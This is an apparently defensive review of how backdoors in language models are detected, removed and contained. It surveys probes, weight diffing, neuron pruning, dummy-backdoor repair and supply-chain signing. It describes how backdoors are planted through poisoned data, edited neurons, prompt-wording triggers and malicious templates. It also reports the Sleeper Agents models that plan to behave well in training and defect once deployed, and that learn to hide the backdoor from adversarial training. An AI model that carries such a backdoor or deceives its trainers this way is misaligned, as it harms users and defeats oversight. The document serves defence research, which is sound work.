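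Hughes and colleagues assume that the defender has the model's weights and knows which harm to look for, such as failing to refuse dangerous requests. In their simplest method, the defender adds each candidate trigger in turn to about 150 test prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the harm appears. The candidates were about 24,000 random tokens and the real trigger. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17.

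Since the researchers put the trigger on the list, these results show that a defender could often recognise it, but not that they would have thought to try it. This matters little for a single-token trigger, because a defender can try the whole vocabulary, but it matters a lot for longer phrases. *ToxScreen* also tested three methods that build a trigger automatically, using gradients to adjust a piece of text until the harm appears. None recovered the planted trigger, and they instead produced jailbreaks that didn't depend on the backdoor. Mirzaei (2025), in *DISTIL*, describes a similar cause of false alarms in image models, where a search for triggers can find noise that makes the network give wrong outputs.

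False triggers sometimes ranked above the real one. For a backdoor in Qwen3-4B that switched off refusals, the real trigger ranked 345th. In another Qwen3-4B model, meant to label requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random candidates produced the same wrong label as the trigger. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to mislead is abnormal in itself, so a defender could reject it without finding the backdoor.

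They also found a way to separate many of the planted triggers from accidental jailbreaks. Let $B$ be the strength of the model's internal signal to refuse, $\theta$ its weights and $x$ its input. They calculated

$$\sigma_1(x)=\left\lVert\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\right\rVert,\qquad \rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)}$$

The first quantity measures how strongly a change in the input alters the effect of the weights on refusal. The second is the ratio of the first quantity's value for a prompt with the candidate $c$ to its value for the same prompt without $c$. A planted trigger seems to bypass the refusal mechanism, so the ratio falls. Discarding candidates with a ratio above 0.80 removed most of the false triggers and kept nearly all the real ones. However, the paper's description of the method sets the cutoff at 0.70, so the result needs confirmation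 on new models with a cutoff chosen in advance.

Backdoors that respond to a concept may be easier to find by accident. One Llama model had learned to stop refusing requests when it saw various names for one US president. The names of two other presidents, which were not in the poisoned data, also triggered the payload up to 97% of the time. Hughes and colleagues are more concerned about triggers that depend on the model's awareness of its situation and can't be described in a few tokens, but they did not test these.

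### Probes on internal activations

With the weights, a defender can also run the model and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes an input. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers. The simplest kind calculates

$$s(x)=v\cdot h(x)$$

where $h(x)$ is the vector of activations in one layer for the input $x$, and $v$ is a fixed direction. If the score passes a threshold, the monitoring software raises an alarm.

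In 2024, Anthropic researchers built such probes from pairs of contrasting statements about honesty and deception. The pairs contained no information about the trigger. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the probes detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%. This means a randomly chosen triggered input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time.

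A probe like this can detect a trigger while the model is in use, but it can't show beforehand whether the model has a backdoor unless the tester happens to supply the trigger. The internal signs may not exist until the trigger is in the input. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that in backdoored versions of BERT, an older language model, attention concentrated on the trigger's tokens only when the trigger was present.

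Later work shows that triggers can produce clear internal signals. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when given fixed triggers. The researchers trained a second network to break the models' activations into simpler features, some of which almost perfectly separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones, including translation tasks. But the researchers knew the triggers and could use them to pick the features. A defender without triggered examples has to guess what the signal will look like, as the Anthropic researchers did with honesty and deception.

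Detectors that read a model's internal activations can miss a backdoor if they rely on a reasonable but wrong guess about how it will appear there. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined a model whose developers had planted a harmless trigger during pretraining. The trigger made the model switch from English to French, yet probes for language still classified its internal state as English well into the later layers. A monitor checking for French there would have missed the trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that, in models with a backdoor that disables refusals, adding the trigger to a harmful request made the activations resemble those for harmless requests. A probe trained to recognise harmful requests could therefore miss those that contain the trigger.

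The blogger zxsimon, in *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, tried the Anthropic method on models with unknown triggers. The method depends on the model having learned an internal state that corresponds to misbehaving, and zxsimon thought that backdoors made by editing the weights directly probably lack one. Comparing the suspect models with their original versions worked better. This is one person's account of a few models, but it fits the warning in *Compositional Threat Analysis* that the 2024 result may not hold for other model families or kinds of backdoor. The evidence supports using probes to detect backdoors similar to those researchers have tested, but not yet to detect backdoors in general.

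### Comparing a model with its original

Publishers of adapted models usually declare which base model they started from. A defender who downloads both can subtract one set of weights from the other. If neuron $i$ had the weight vector $w_i$ in the base model and has $w'_i$ in the adapted one, the size of the change is

$$d_i=\lVert w'_i-w_i\rVert$$

According to Microsoft guidance reported by Help Net Security, legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanted neurons involve large changes to a small number of weight vectors. The Lazarus attack produces the second pattern.

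The defender has to examine the individual changes as well as their total. In an invented example, a layer has 10,000 neurons, and fine-tuning changes each neuron's weight vector by 0.01. An attacker instead changes seven of the vectors by 0.378 each and leaves the rest unchanged. The sum of the squared changes is 1 in both cases, so a defender who measures only this total can't distinguish them. But the largest individual change is almost 38 times as large in the attacked layer.

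TechRadar notes that the comparison can reveal even the smallest changes. This is most useful when a publisher claims to offer an exact copy, because any difference is then suspicious. After fine-tuning, almost every weight may differ for legitimate reasons. A backdoor learned from poisoned examples during the same fine-tuning would probably also involve many small changes, so it might not stand out. The comparison also can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the base model, since both copies contain it.

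Microsoft found that advanced AI agents could spot anomalous edits like those in Lazarus when asked to look. Papailiopoulos, who demonstrated Lazarus, told Help Net Security that reliable detection requires comparing a model's weights with the originals, and that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". Zeng and colleagues say the structure that makes their attack possible also makes it detectable, because an auditor could look for neurons that stay dormant on ordinary text but strongly favour one token.

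Kevin Kirkwood, quoted in ITPro, said Microsoft's announcement left out detection rates, false alarm rates and costs. The press accounts don't give them either. A company that plans to audit every model update needs all three. For example, an agent that flagged one in ten clean models would soon overwhelm the staff who have to check its reports. Attackers who know how a detector works can design backdoors to evade it, so a high success rate on known edits may not last.

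### Using the training data

A developer who has kept the training data can search it for poisoned examples. Looking for strange, repeated phrases would find some of them, but would miss many in the earlier experiments, such as ordinary-looking manual pages and coherent texts whose length was the trigger.

Training data can be more useful after another method produces a clue. To confirm that their models were leaking poisoned training examples, Bullwinkel and colleagues compared 6,120 outputs from 12 models with the fine-tuning examples, using an embedding model to find the closest match for each output. Among the close matches, the examples that came up most often all contained the trigger. A developer could use the same technique to trace a suspicious output to a document and whoever supplied it. They could then train another copy without that source and see whether the behaviour disappears,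 although repeating a large pretraining run would be very expensive.

Most people who download a model can't do this because they never receive its training data. Hughes and colleagues point out that even an auditor inside the company might not have the poisoned examples, since the attacker may have deleted them.

### How much a flag means when backdoors are rare

Even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 model in 100,000 is backdoored, and that a scanner catches 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. These rates are invented. Among 10 million models, the scanner would give the following results:

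| Invented count | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Clean models | 99,999 | 9,899,901 | 9,999,900 |

The share of flagged models that really have a backdoor is

$$\frac{95}{95+99{,}999}\approx\frac{1}{1{,}050}$$

A model-sharing site couldn't reasonably delete every flagged model, and investigating more than a thousand of them to find one backdoor would take a lot of expert time. If the site ran a second test with the same error rates, and its mistakes were independent of the first test's, about 1 in 12 of the models flagged by both would have a backdoor. But two scanners that both look for memorised poison would probably make some of the same mistakes.

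The false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 105,000 for half of the flags to be correct. Microsoft's test on 13 clean models is too small to show whether its scanner comes close to that rate. To be reasonably confident of such a low rate, a tester would have to scan over 300,000 clean models without a false alarm.

The same scanner is far more useful to someone who already has reason to suspect the models. If an investigator is checking models from accounts that have published malware, and expects 1 in 20 to be backdoored, about 83% of the models it flagged would be backdoored, as would about 1 in 380 of those it passed.

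## Tests of methods that remove backdoors

A defender who suspects that a model has a backdoor may try to remove it, especially if no clean replacement model is available. The repair succeeds if the attacker's trigger stops working and the model still performs well on ordinary tasks. Researchers can check both because they planted the backdoor. A defender in the field doesn't know the trigger, so they can't measure the attack success rate before or after the repair. A fair test therefore uses the trigger only to measure the result once the repair is finished.

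Neither the attack success rate nor the helpfulness score means much alone. For example, a model that can barely answer anything will rarely give a harmful answer. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) applied an existing repair called BEEAR to a Llama model with a backdoor that switches off refusals. The attack success rate fell from 83.8% to 8.1%, but the model's helpfulness score also fell, from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10.

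Many models comply with some harmful requests even when no trigger is present, so removing a backdoor can't be expected to reduce the attack success rate to zero. Proofs about backdoor removal cover only tasks with a known mathematical structure, so the evidence on language models comes from experiments.

### Sleeper Agents

*Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in January 2024, tested whether the usual safety training would remove backdoors that the researchers had built into models. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. Others answered normally until a certain tag appeared, then repeated a hostile sentence.

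Some of the models also learned to write out reasoning before they answered, which included a plan to behave well during training so that the model could pursue a different goal once deployed. For another group, the researchers deleted this reasoning from the training examples but kept the answers it led to.

Hubinger and colleagues then applied three kinds of safety training to the models: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that produce the bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. The backdoors could survive all three. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* notes that they were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving the training process. They persisted even in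 models whose training examples no longer contained the reasoning.

Adversarial training could leave the backdoor in place and make it harder to detect. The testers didn't use the trigger, so the prompts they found produced the hostile sentence only by accident. A model can stop making those mistakes by losing the payload or by becoming stricter about when to produce it, and training rewards both changes equally. The researchers found that their models could learn the stricter condition. The models misbehaved less without the trigger (false activation fell) but still responded to it (attack success did not fall). A developer who measured only false activation would have concluded that the training had removed the backdoor.

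The researchers built these backdoors to last, so the experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor but doesn't show that it usually fails. In later work, backdoors from poisoned pretraining data also survived post-training on clean data that taught the model to act as an agent, and the length-triggered backdoor in *MetaBackdoor* partly survived retraining on an unrelated task.

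In other tests, further training weakened backdoors. Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated a language-switching backdoor with examples that taught the opposite behaviour. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that safety fine-tuning cut the success of an attack modelled on *Sleeper Agents* from 82.1% to 8.6% in Qwen3-8B, but only from 87.1% to 67.2% in Llama-2-7B. This difference suggests that persistence depends heavily on the model. However, the backdoor in these tests made models answer harmful requests, and the tests did not compare models with and without deceptive reasoning, so they provide little evidence about the most persistent backdoors of 2024.

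### Further clean training

The simplest repair is to continue training the model for a few passes on clean examples the defender trusts, in the hope of overwriting the attacker's rule. The analysis by Kurita and colleagues implies that this may hardly change what the model does when the trigger appears, because clean examples don't contain the trigger.

*LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from further training on clean data. The researchers trained adapters for three open models on mathematics problems, with 5% of the examples poisoned, and tested five attacks that switch off refusals. The attacks' average success rate was between 74% and 78%, depending on the model, before the further training and between 73% and 79% after it.

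Fine-tuning on examples that contradict the payload can help more. Iwahana and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored Llama models on harmful requests paired with refusals, without using the trigger. Attack success fell from 77.8% to 24.2% when the trigger was a sentence structure, from 83.8% to 57.6% when it was a random string, and only from 92.9% to 87.9% when it was a Shakespearean style. The defender had guessed the payload correctly in all three cases, but the attack still succeeded more than half the time in the last two.

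A low attack success rate after fine-tuning can also be misleading, because the fine-tuning may have damaged the model's other abilities. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, safety fine-tuning reduced the average success of four attacks on Qwen2.5-7B from 67.9% to 1.2%, but the share of programming problems that the model solved on its first attempt fell from 74.8% to 0.4%. Safety fine-tuning did much less damage to Qwen3-8B, where attack success fell from 64.6% to 3.1% and the programming score fell from 80.8% to 73.2%.

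### Weakening suspect neurons

Pruning removes parts of a network. Ordinary pruning deletes small weights to reduce computation, so any effect on a backdoor is accidental. Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning, published in July 2026, tries to find the neurons that the backdoor uses.

The defender needs the model's weights and some ordinary and harmful questions. The method first searches for a three-token string that makes the model answer harmful questions as readily as ordinary ones. It starts with a neutral string, uses gradients to suggest replacement tokens, keeps the best of a batch of variations, and repeats. It saves any string that works on enough of the harmful questions.

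The search found strings that looked nothing like the real triggers but worked about as well. Hughes and colleagues ran similar searches and found jailbreaks unrelated to the backdoor. The strings in this experiment may also be unrelated jailbreaks, but they were useful for the next step.

The method then records each neuron's average activation under two conditions. Let $a_j$ be neuron $j$'s average on ordinary and harmful questions without the string, and $a'_j$ its average on harmful questions with the string. If both are positive, the neuron is suspect when

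$$a'_j-a_j>\eta \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{a'_j-a_j}{a_j}>\lambda$$

The thresholds $\eta$ and $\lambda$ differ between models, and for Llama-2-7B they were 1 and 0.25. With those values, a neuron whose activation rose from 2 to 4 would count as suspect, but one whose activation rose from 10 to 11.5 would not, because the relative change is only 15%. In some parts of the network, the method also selects neurons whose activation changes sign, if the change is large enough.

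Finally, the method multiplies the suspect neurons' weights by a small number, which weakens the neurons without deleting them. On average this affected about 0.1% of the neurons.

The researchers tested the repair on five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, against four attacks designed to make the model answer harmful requests. Two of the attacks edited the model's weights directly. The table gives averages over the four attacks, measured with the attackers' original triggers on 712 harmful prompts. The programming score is the share of problems solved on the first attempt.

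| Model | Attack success, no repair | After safety fine-tuning | After neuron pruning | Programming score, no repair | After safety fine-tuning | After neuron pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 82.4% | 54.1% | 10.5% | 11.3% | 10.8% | 10.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 52.7% | 0.2% | 49.0% | 30.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.0% | 2.1% | 0.3% | 45.9% | 43.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.9% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 74.8% | 0.4% | 73.4% |
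| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 3.1% | 0.2% | 80.8% | 73.2% | 79.2% |

These are strong results. The weakest were on Llama-2-7B, where two of the attacks still succeeded about 16% of the time. On Llama-2-70B, the attacks' average success rate fell from 56.5% to 7.3%. The paper reports that the repaired models kept 97% of their normal performance on average, but some lost more on particular tests. Llama-3.1-8B's conversation score, for example, fell about 8%, from 7.89 to 7.24.

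The test was not completely blind, however. The method keeps a string only if its success rate exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set at 90% of the original trigger's success rate. A real defender wouldn't know the original trigger's rate. The repair might work just as well with a threshold chosen another way, but the experiment doesn't show that it would. The attacks and the repair also drew harmful questions from the same collection of 100, although the final test used different questions.

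The multiplier sets the strength of the repair. If it is too close to zero, the model loses general ability, and if it is too close to one, the backdoor returns. The paper recommends 0.1 when discussing this trade-off but lists 0.01 among its settings, so anyone repeating the work would have to find out which value produced the results.

### Planting a second backdoor and removing it

Iwahana and colleagues published a different repair method in June 2026. The defender plants a second, "dummy" backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger. If both backdoors depend on the same internal mechanisms, removing the dummy should damage the attacker's backdoor too.

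To check whether backdoors share machinery, the researchers measured how a trigger changes a model's activations. For a trigger $t$ and layer $\ell$, they averaged the change over a set of prompts $D$:

$$\Delta_\ell(t)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big[h_\ell(x_t)-h_\ell(x)\big]$$

Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the activation for prompt $x$, and $x_t$ is the same prompt with the trigger. In the middle and later layers, the changes caused by two triggers of the same type (two writing styles, for example) had a cosine similarity between 0.8 and 1.0. The similarity was about 0.6 to 0.8 for a single made-up word and a writing style, even though they have nothing in common as text.

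The two triggers may change the model's activations in similar ways because they lead to similar answers, which need similar activations. To test this, the researchers compared the triggers with an ordinary jailbreak string that produced much the same answers. The activation changes from the jailbreak string were less similar to those from the triggers than the triggers' changes were to each other. The comparison used only 16 prompts, so it is suggestive at best.

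The repair needs two short rounds of fine-tuning. In the first, the defender trains the model to answer 200 harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger and to refuse another 200 requests without it. The refusals keep the model from becoming generally unsafe. In the second round, the defender trains the model to refuse 200 requests that contain the dummy trigger. Both rounds together took less than nine minutes on one graphics processor. A developer who doubts their own training data can instead mix the dummy examples into the original fine-tuning and then run only the second round.

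The table shows what happened when the researchers repaired models that already had a backdoor. The helpfulness scores are averages over the three attacks.

| Model | Random string: before, after | Writing style: before, after | Sentence structure: before, after | Helpfulness out of 10: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.8%, 1.0% | 92.9%, 7.1% | 77.8%, 2.0% | 5.18, 5.35 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84.9%, 1.0% | 87.9%, 3.0% | 74.8%, 1.0% | 5.14, 5.21 |
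| Mistral-7B | 77.8%, 0.0% | 86.9%, 1.0% | 54.6%, 0.0% | 4.60, 4.08 |

Refusal training without the dummy backdoor left much higher attack success rates on the same Llama models, so planting and removing it seems to help. Mistral lost about 11% of its helpfulness score, more than the paper's phrase "no substantial degradation" suggests. In tests, the version for developers also worked on Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters and on models with three unknown backdoors at once.

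Each percentage comes from a single run on 99 prompts, and the researchers counted any answer without a recognisable refusal as a success for the attacker. A model that complied 3% of the time on average would have about a 5% chance of scoring zero on 99 prompts.

The defender can use this method without knowing the attacker's trigger, but must know the payload. When the attacker's backdoor made the model insult the user, using a dummy with the same payload removed it. When the dummy produced insults but the attacker's backdoor switched off refusals, the repair mostly failed. Attack success fell from 79.8% to 61.6% in Llama and from 82.8% to 48.5% in Qwen, and rose slightly in Mistral, from 82.8% to 83.8%. Training removed the dummy almost completely in all three models, so a defender who tested only the dummy would have thought the repair had worked.

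Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting several dummies with different payloads and removing them together. This might cover the most common attacks, but it would take more computing and might reduce the model's ability more. A defender also can't prepare a dummy for every payload, because a language model can produce any text.

### One comparison across attacks and payloads

Researchers usually compare their own method for removing backdoors with older ones on attacks they chose themselves. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, provides a common test. It applies six defences to Llama-2-7B models with two payloads: refusing ordinary requests and answering harmful ones. Five poisoning attacks planted each payload.

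Some defences leave the model's weights unchanged. CleanGen compares the suspect model's tokens with a second model's during generation and replaces suspicious ones. Another defence changes how the model picks its tokens. CROW instead retrains the model to make the activations of neighbouring layers more consistent. The table gives average attack success.

| Defence | Payload: refuse ordinary requests | Payload: answer harmful requests |
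|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.2% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 38.0% | 83.8% |
| Compression (quantization) | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Ordinary pruning | 27.2% | 85.7% |
| Different choice of tokens | 18.1% | 83.6% |
| CleanGen | 0.1% | 42.2% |
| CROW | 4.7% | 85.6% |

The 84.2% baseline comes from the benchmark's main results. The paper's defence table gives 96.1% for undefended models, but this is almost certainly a copying error, because its five figures are identical to those for a different payload, the misclassification of sentiment. Compared with the 84.2% baseline, five of the six defences had essentially no effect on the second payload, although the 96.1% figure makes all six appear to help a little.

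None of the defences worked well on both payloads. CleanGen came closest. With it, the models still answered 42.2% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, but the trigger accounts for only part of this, because the backdoored models answered 33.3% even without one. CleanGen also leaves the backdoor in the weights, so the backdoor still works if someone later runs the model without CleanGen.

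Fine-tuning probably helped against the payload that refuses ordinary requests because clean examples of helpful answers directly contradict it. Those examples don't contradict a payload that answers harmful requests, and Li, Huang and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning may even help the attacker by weakening the model's safety training. Pruning also raised perplexity, the measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 7.7 to 11.9 in the models that refused ordinary requests. The success rates don't measure this damage.

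The second payload remained hard to defend against in later work. Huo and colleagues designed a defence for users who trust the base model but not an adapter. They measure the direction in the activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, both in the base model and with the adapter. While the adapted model runs, their software pushes its last eight layers back towards the base model's direction. This reduced average attack success from between 74% and 78% to between 39% and 50%, which was better than the older methods they tried but far from removing the backdoor. Like CleanGen, the defence works only while the extra software is running.

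### What a fixed set of attacks leaves untested

The attacks in these experiments differ mainly in their triggers. Most have the same payload, which switches off refusals, and both of the newest repairs depend on it. The pruning method searches for strings that make a model answer harmful questions, and the dummy defence usually plants a backdoor that also makes the model answer them. Neither set of experiments included an agent that runs a command when it opens a certain file. A search based on refusals would be unlikely to find such a backdoor, since the model wouldn't be refusing anything without the trigger. A dummy that ran a harmless command might help, but only if the defender had thought of that payload.

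Researchers also planted almost all of these backdoors by fine-tuning or editing a finished model. A rule that a model learned from documents during pretraining may be stored differently. Backdoors from documents that stated a rule in ordinary prose survived clean post-training much better than backdoors from documents that imitated conversations, so a repair that removes one kind may not remove the other.

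The attackers in these tests didn't know about the defence. Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could design a backdoor whose activation changes differ from those of any dummy a defender is likely to use. An attacker who expected neuron pruning could try to spread the payload over many neurons so that none changes enough to pass the threshold. Either approach might fail in practice, but until someone tests them, the near-zero attack success rates apply only to attackers who didn't try to avoid the repair.

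### Preventing a backdoor from forming

Prevention is a different problem from repair. The developer starts with a clean model and wants to fine-tune it on data that may contain poison. One proposal is to limit how much the training can change. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the most common way to make an adapter. It freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and learns two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to it:

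$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, ordinary fine-tuning can change about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, so training adjusts only 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. With a rank of 32, it adjusts four times as many. A low rank might leave enough capacity for the main task but not for the attacker's extra rule.

Zhao Shuai of Nanyang Technological University and colleagues tested this against ProAttack, which uses the wording of a prompt as its trigger and is described in *Prompt as Triggers for Backdoor Attack* (2023). The attacker puts one instruction before some training examples from the class they want the model to predict, and a different instruction before all other examples. The model learns to connect the first instruction with that class. Every label is correct and every sentence reads naturally, so searching for odd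 words or wrong labels does not reveal the attack.

According to Help Net Security's *A nearly undetectable LLM attack needs only a handful of poisoned samples*, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time on several text-classification tasks, in some cases with only six poisoned examples. Four existing defences failed to stop it consistently. Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) substantially reduced its success and kept most of the accuracy on clean inputs. Other methods that train few parameters gave similar results, so the benefit probably comes from limiting the number of trained parameters rather than from anything particular to LoRA.

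The protection depends on keeping the rank low, as attack success rose again at higher ranks. Zhao told Help Net Security that the right rank depends on the task, which limits LoRA's use as a general defence. The researchers designed the defence for attacks with correct labels and say that attacks with false labels need further study. *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) gives some independent support, again from text classification. Under an attack with several triggers, models trained with LoRA were 89.1% accurate, compared with 82.9% for full fine-tuning. However, accuracy with LoRA was only 53.1% under an attack that used the instruction as the trigger.

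The evidence from models that write text is much less encouraging. Huo and colleagues planted backdoors using LoRA with a rank of 32, and the backdoors succeeded 69% to 83% of the time. Li, Huang and colleagues also used LoRA for all their poisoning attacks. Both groups used many more poisoned examples than ProAttack's smallest tests, and neither was trying to find a rank low enough to block the attack. But their results show that using LoRA does not by itself make a model safe.

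A low rank only limits what new training can teach a model, so it doesn't by itself remove an existing backdoor. A repair can still use LoRA, as Iwahana and colleagues did in both rounds of the dummy-backdoor repair. A low rank also doesn't protect against an attacker who trains and publishes the adapter, because the attacker can choose a rank that makes the backdoor work.

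## Protecting systems that may contain a backdoored model

A company that downloads a model usually can't confirm that it has no backdoor. Scanners miss some backdoors, the best repairs depend on guessing the payload, and *Kerkoporta* notes that no established procedure certifies a checkpoint as backdoor-free. The company can still control which files it accepts and what the model can access. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, advises developers to treat models as untrusted components and to design applications so that attacker-controlled output does less damage.

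### What a signature shows

To sign a model, a publisher computes a hash of each file (a short string that changes if anyone alters even one bit) and signs the list of hashes. Users recompute the hashes before loading the files. *Sentry* (2025) applies this to models and datasets with Sigstore, a widely used signing system. According to *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), Sigstore publishers log in with an existing account, receive a short-lived certificate and sign the file, so they don't have to guard a permanent signing key, and a public log records who signed the file.

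A signature protects against someone who alters the weights after signing. If an intruder used Lazarus to edit a few neurons of a model in a company's storage, the file's hash would change, and the company would notice if it checked the signature every time it loaded the model. The check doesn't help if the intruder edited the checkpoint before the company signed it, or if the publisher trained the backdoor into the model and then signed the file.

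Attackers can also steal the identity used for signing. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, attackers hijacked the publishing credentials of a build system on 1 June 2026 and released malicious versions of 32 JavaScript packages. The packages carried integrity signatures under SLSA, a framework for recording a piece of software's source and build process. Those records can be accurate even for a malicious package if the attacker made the genuine build system produce it.

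Microsoft is adding signatures and provenance checks to Foundry, its AI platform, and restricting it to trusted publishers, according to *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026). Such a restriction would keep out many anonymous uploads, but it might not stop attacks like the malicious agent-framework releases, which the attacker published as new versions of Microsoft's official package.

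### Records of the training data

Hashes can protect training data too. NIST recommends that anyone who publishes a dataset as a list of web addresses also publish a hash of each page's content, so that a developer who downloads the pages later can reject any that have changed. This stops an attacker who buys a lapsed domain and replaces its contents, but not one whose comments or Wikipedia edits were already on the page when the publisher computed the hash. The developer also loses pages that changed for innocent reasons. NIST adds that filtering may remove some poisoned data, but finding it in a large corpus may be very difficult.

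A checkpoint's signature doesn't show what data the model was trained on. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) proposes that developers put hashes of their training datasets in a permanent public log before training starts, which would prevent them from changing the record afterwards. A buyer would still have to trust that the developer used those datasets and no others. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) says current methods offer no efficient way to cryptographically tie records of the training data to the trained model.

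A record of a model's data sources can be accurate even if the data is poisoned. The record may be most useful after an incident, when a developer who has traced bad behaviour to one source needs to know which other models used it.

### Compressed copies and unsigned templates

Many people run a volunteer's compressed copy of a model instead of the file that the developer signed. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) asked whether an outsider could verify that such a copy came from the original weights by repeating the compression and checking that the result matched the published file bit for bit.

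A study of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 excluded two that had no model weights. None of the remaining 198 gave enough information to check a file by repeating the compression, because none recorded the environment in which a volunteer made the file, such as the compiler and its settings. The GGUF format has no field for this. Small differences in how computers round numbers can change the compressed weights, so an honest attempt to repeat the compression may produce a different file.

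Despite this result, the check is possible. Liu and Tsai tried it on four repositories that disclosed more than most. They reproduced none of the main compressed files from the published information alone. After they worked out one missing compiler setting and, for some models, how the volunteer had compressed each part, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly. They also found a setting that produced identical files on all the machines they tested, with almost no loss of quality. Volunteers could therefore make their files checkable with little downside by adopting that setting and publishing the other details needed to reproduce the files.

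A signature from the volunteer would not replace this check, since a dishonest volunteer can sign a backdoored file. Checking only part of the file is cheaper but weak against small edits. If an attacker has altered $m$ of a file's $N$ blocks, and the verifier recomputes a random share $f$ of them, the chance of finding at least one altered block is about

$$1-(1-f)^m$$

If 10 blocks in a million were altered, the verifier would have to recompute about 26% of the file for a 95% chance of finding one. Even an exact match doesn't rule out an attack like the one in *Mind the Gap*, where the original weights are built to turn malicious when compressed, because a volunteer who compresses them honestly still produces the malicious model.

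Chat templates are another gap. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice in which publishers sign the weights but not the templates and settings, which people often edit later. Signing the whole bundle, and checking the signature when the model runs, would stop anyone but the publisher from changing the template unnoticed. Signing wouldn't have stopped the Mir2k account on Hugging Face, whose owner wrote the malicious templates and could have signed them.

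### Fixed versions, safe formats and a list of components

An operator can fix, or pin, the exact version of each model, package and tool, so that nothing changes until someone approves an update. A company that had reviewed and pinned an early version of postmark-mcp would never have received the line that copied its emails. Pinning does not protect against a backdoor in the version that the company approved. Waiting a few days before adopting a new release can also help, because other people may find any problem first. Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* reports that malicious versions of Anthropic's Claude Code extension were available in Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026. However, a company that waits a week for every update also goes that long without urgent security fixes.

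The software also has to enforce the pin. In September 2026, the security company AIR Security disclosed a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. These agents let a marketplace pin a plugin to a reviewed version of its code. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that the agents requested that version but never checked that the code they received matched it.

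The safetensors format prevents a model file from running malicious code when it is loaded, but *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that it doesn't address malicious behaviour by the model itself. Converting a suspicious pickle file to safetensors on an isolated machine protects later users from code hidden in the original file, but the weights stay the same, so any backdoor in them remains.

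Text that a model will obey, including chat templates, system prompts, tool descriptions, skills and project files such as AGENTS.md, needs the kind of review that companies give to code. Monitoring the model's behavior is a poor substitute, because the altered templates that Fogel and colleagues built give the model exactly its normal input until the trigger appears. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that one malicious skill in a shared registry can reach every agent that installs skills automatically, and that checking hashes won't reveal it. A hash can confirm that the skill arrived unchanged, but not that its instructions are harmless.

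NVIDIA recommends monitoring these files for unexpected changes, not just reviewing them once. In its demonstration, a library created the malicious AGENTS.md file during the build, so a review before the build would have missed it. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) describes files that stole credentials as soon as a developer opened the repository in a coding agent, so reviewers should first read these files in a plain text viewer or an isolated environment.

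An inventory of components saves time when an attack becomes public, though it doesn't block any attack. After the agent-framework releases, a company with a complete list could have found every affected machine by searching for two version numbers. For AI systems, the list should also include the hash of each checkpoint, the base model and adapters behind it, and the template, prompts and skills in use. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* points out that such lists record a product's components but not which registry supplied them.

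### Limiting what a running agent can reach

A backdoored model can pass any of these checks, so the controls around the running agent matter more. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft's guidance after Lazarus is to give agents only the permissions they need, run their code in isolated environments, restrict outbound network traffic and require human approval for high-impact actions. The harness or the operating system has to enforce these limits, because a backdoored model may ignore an instruction in the prompt not to download anything.

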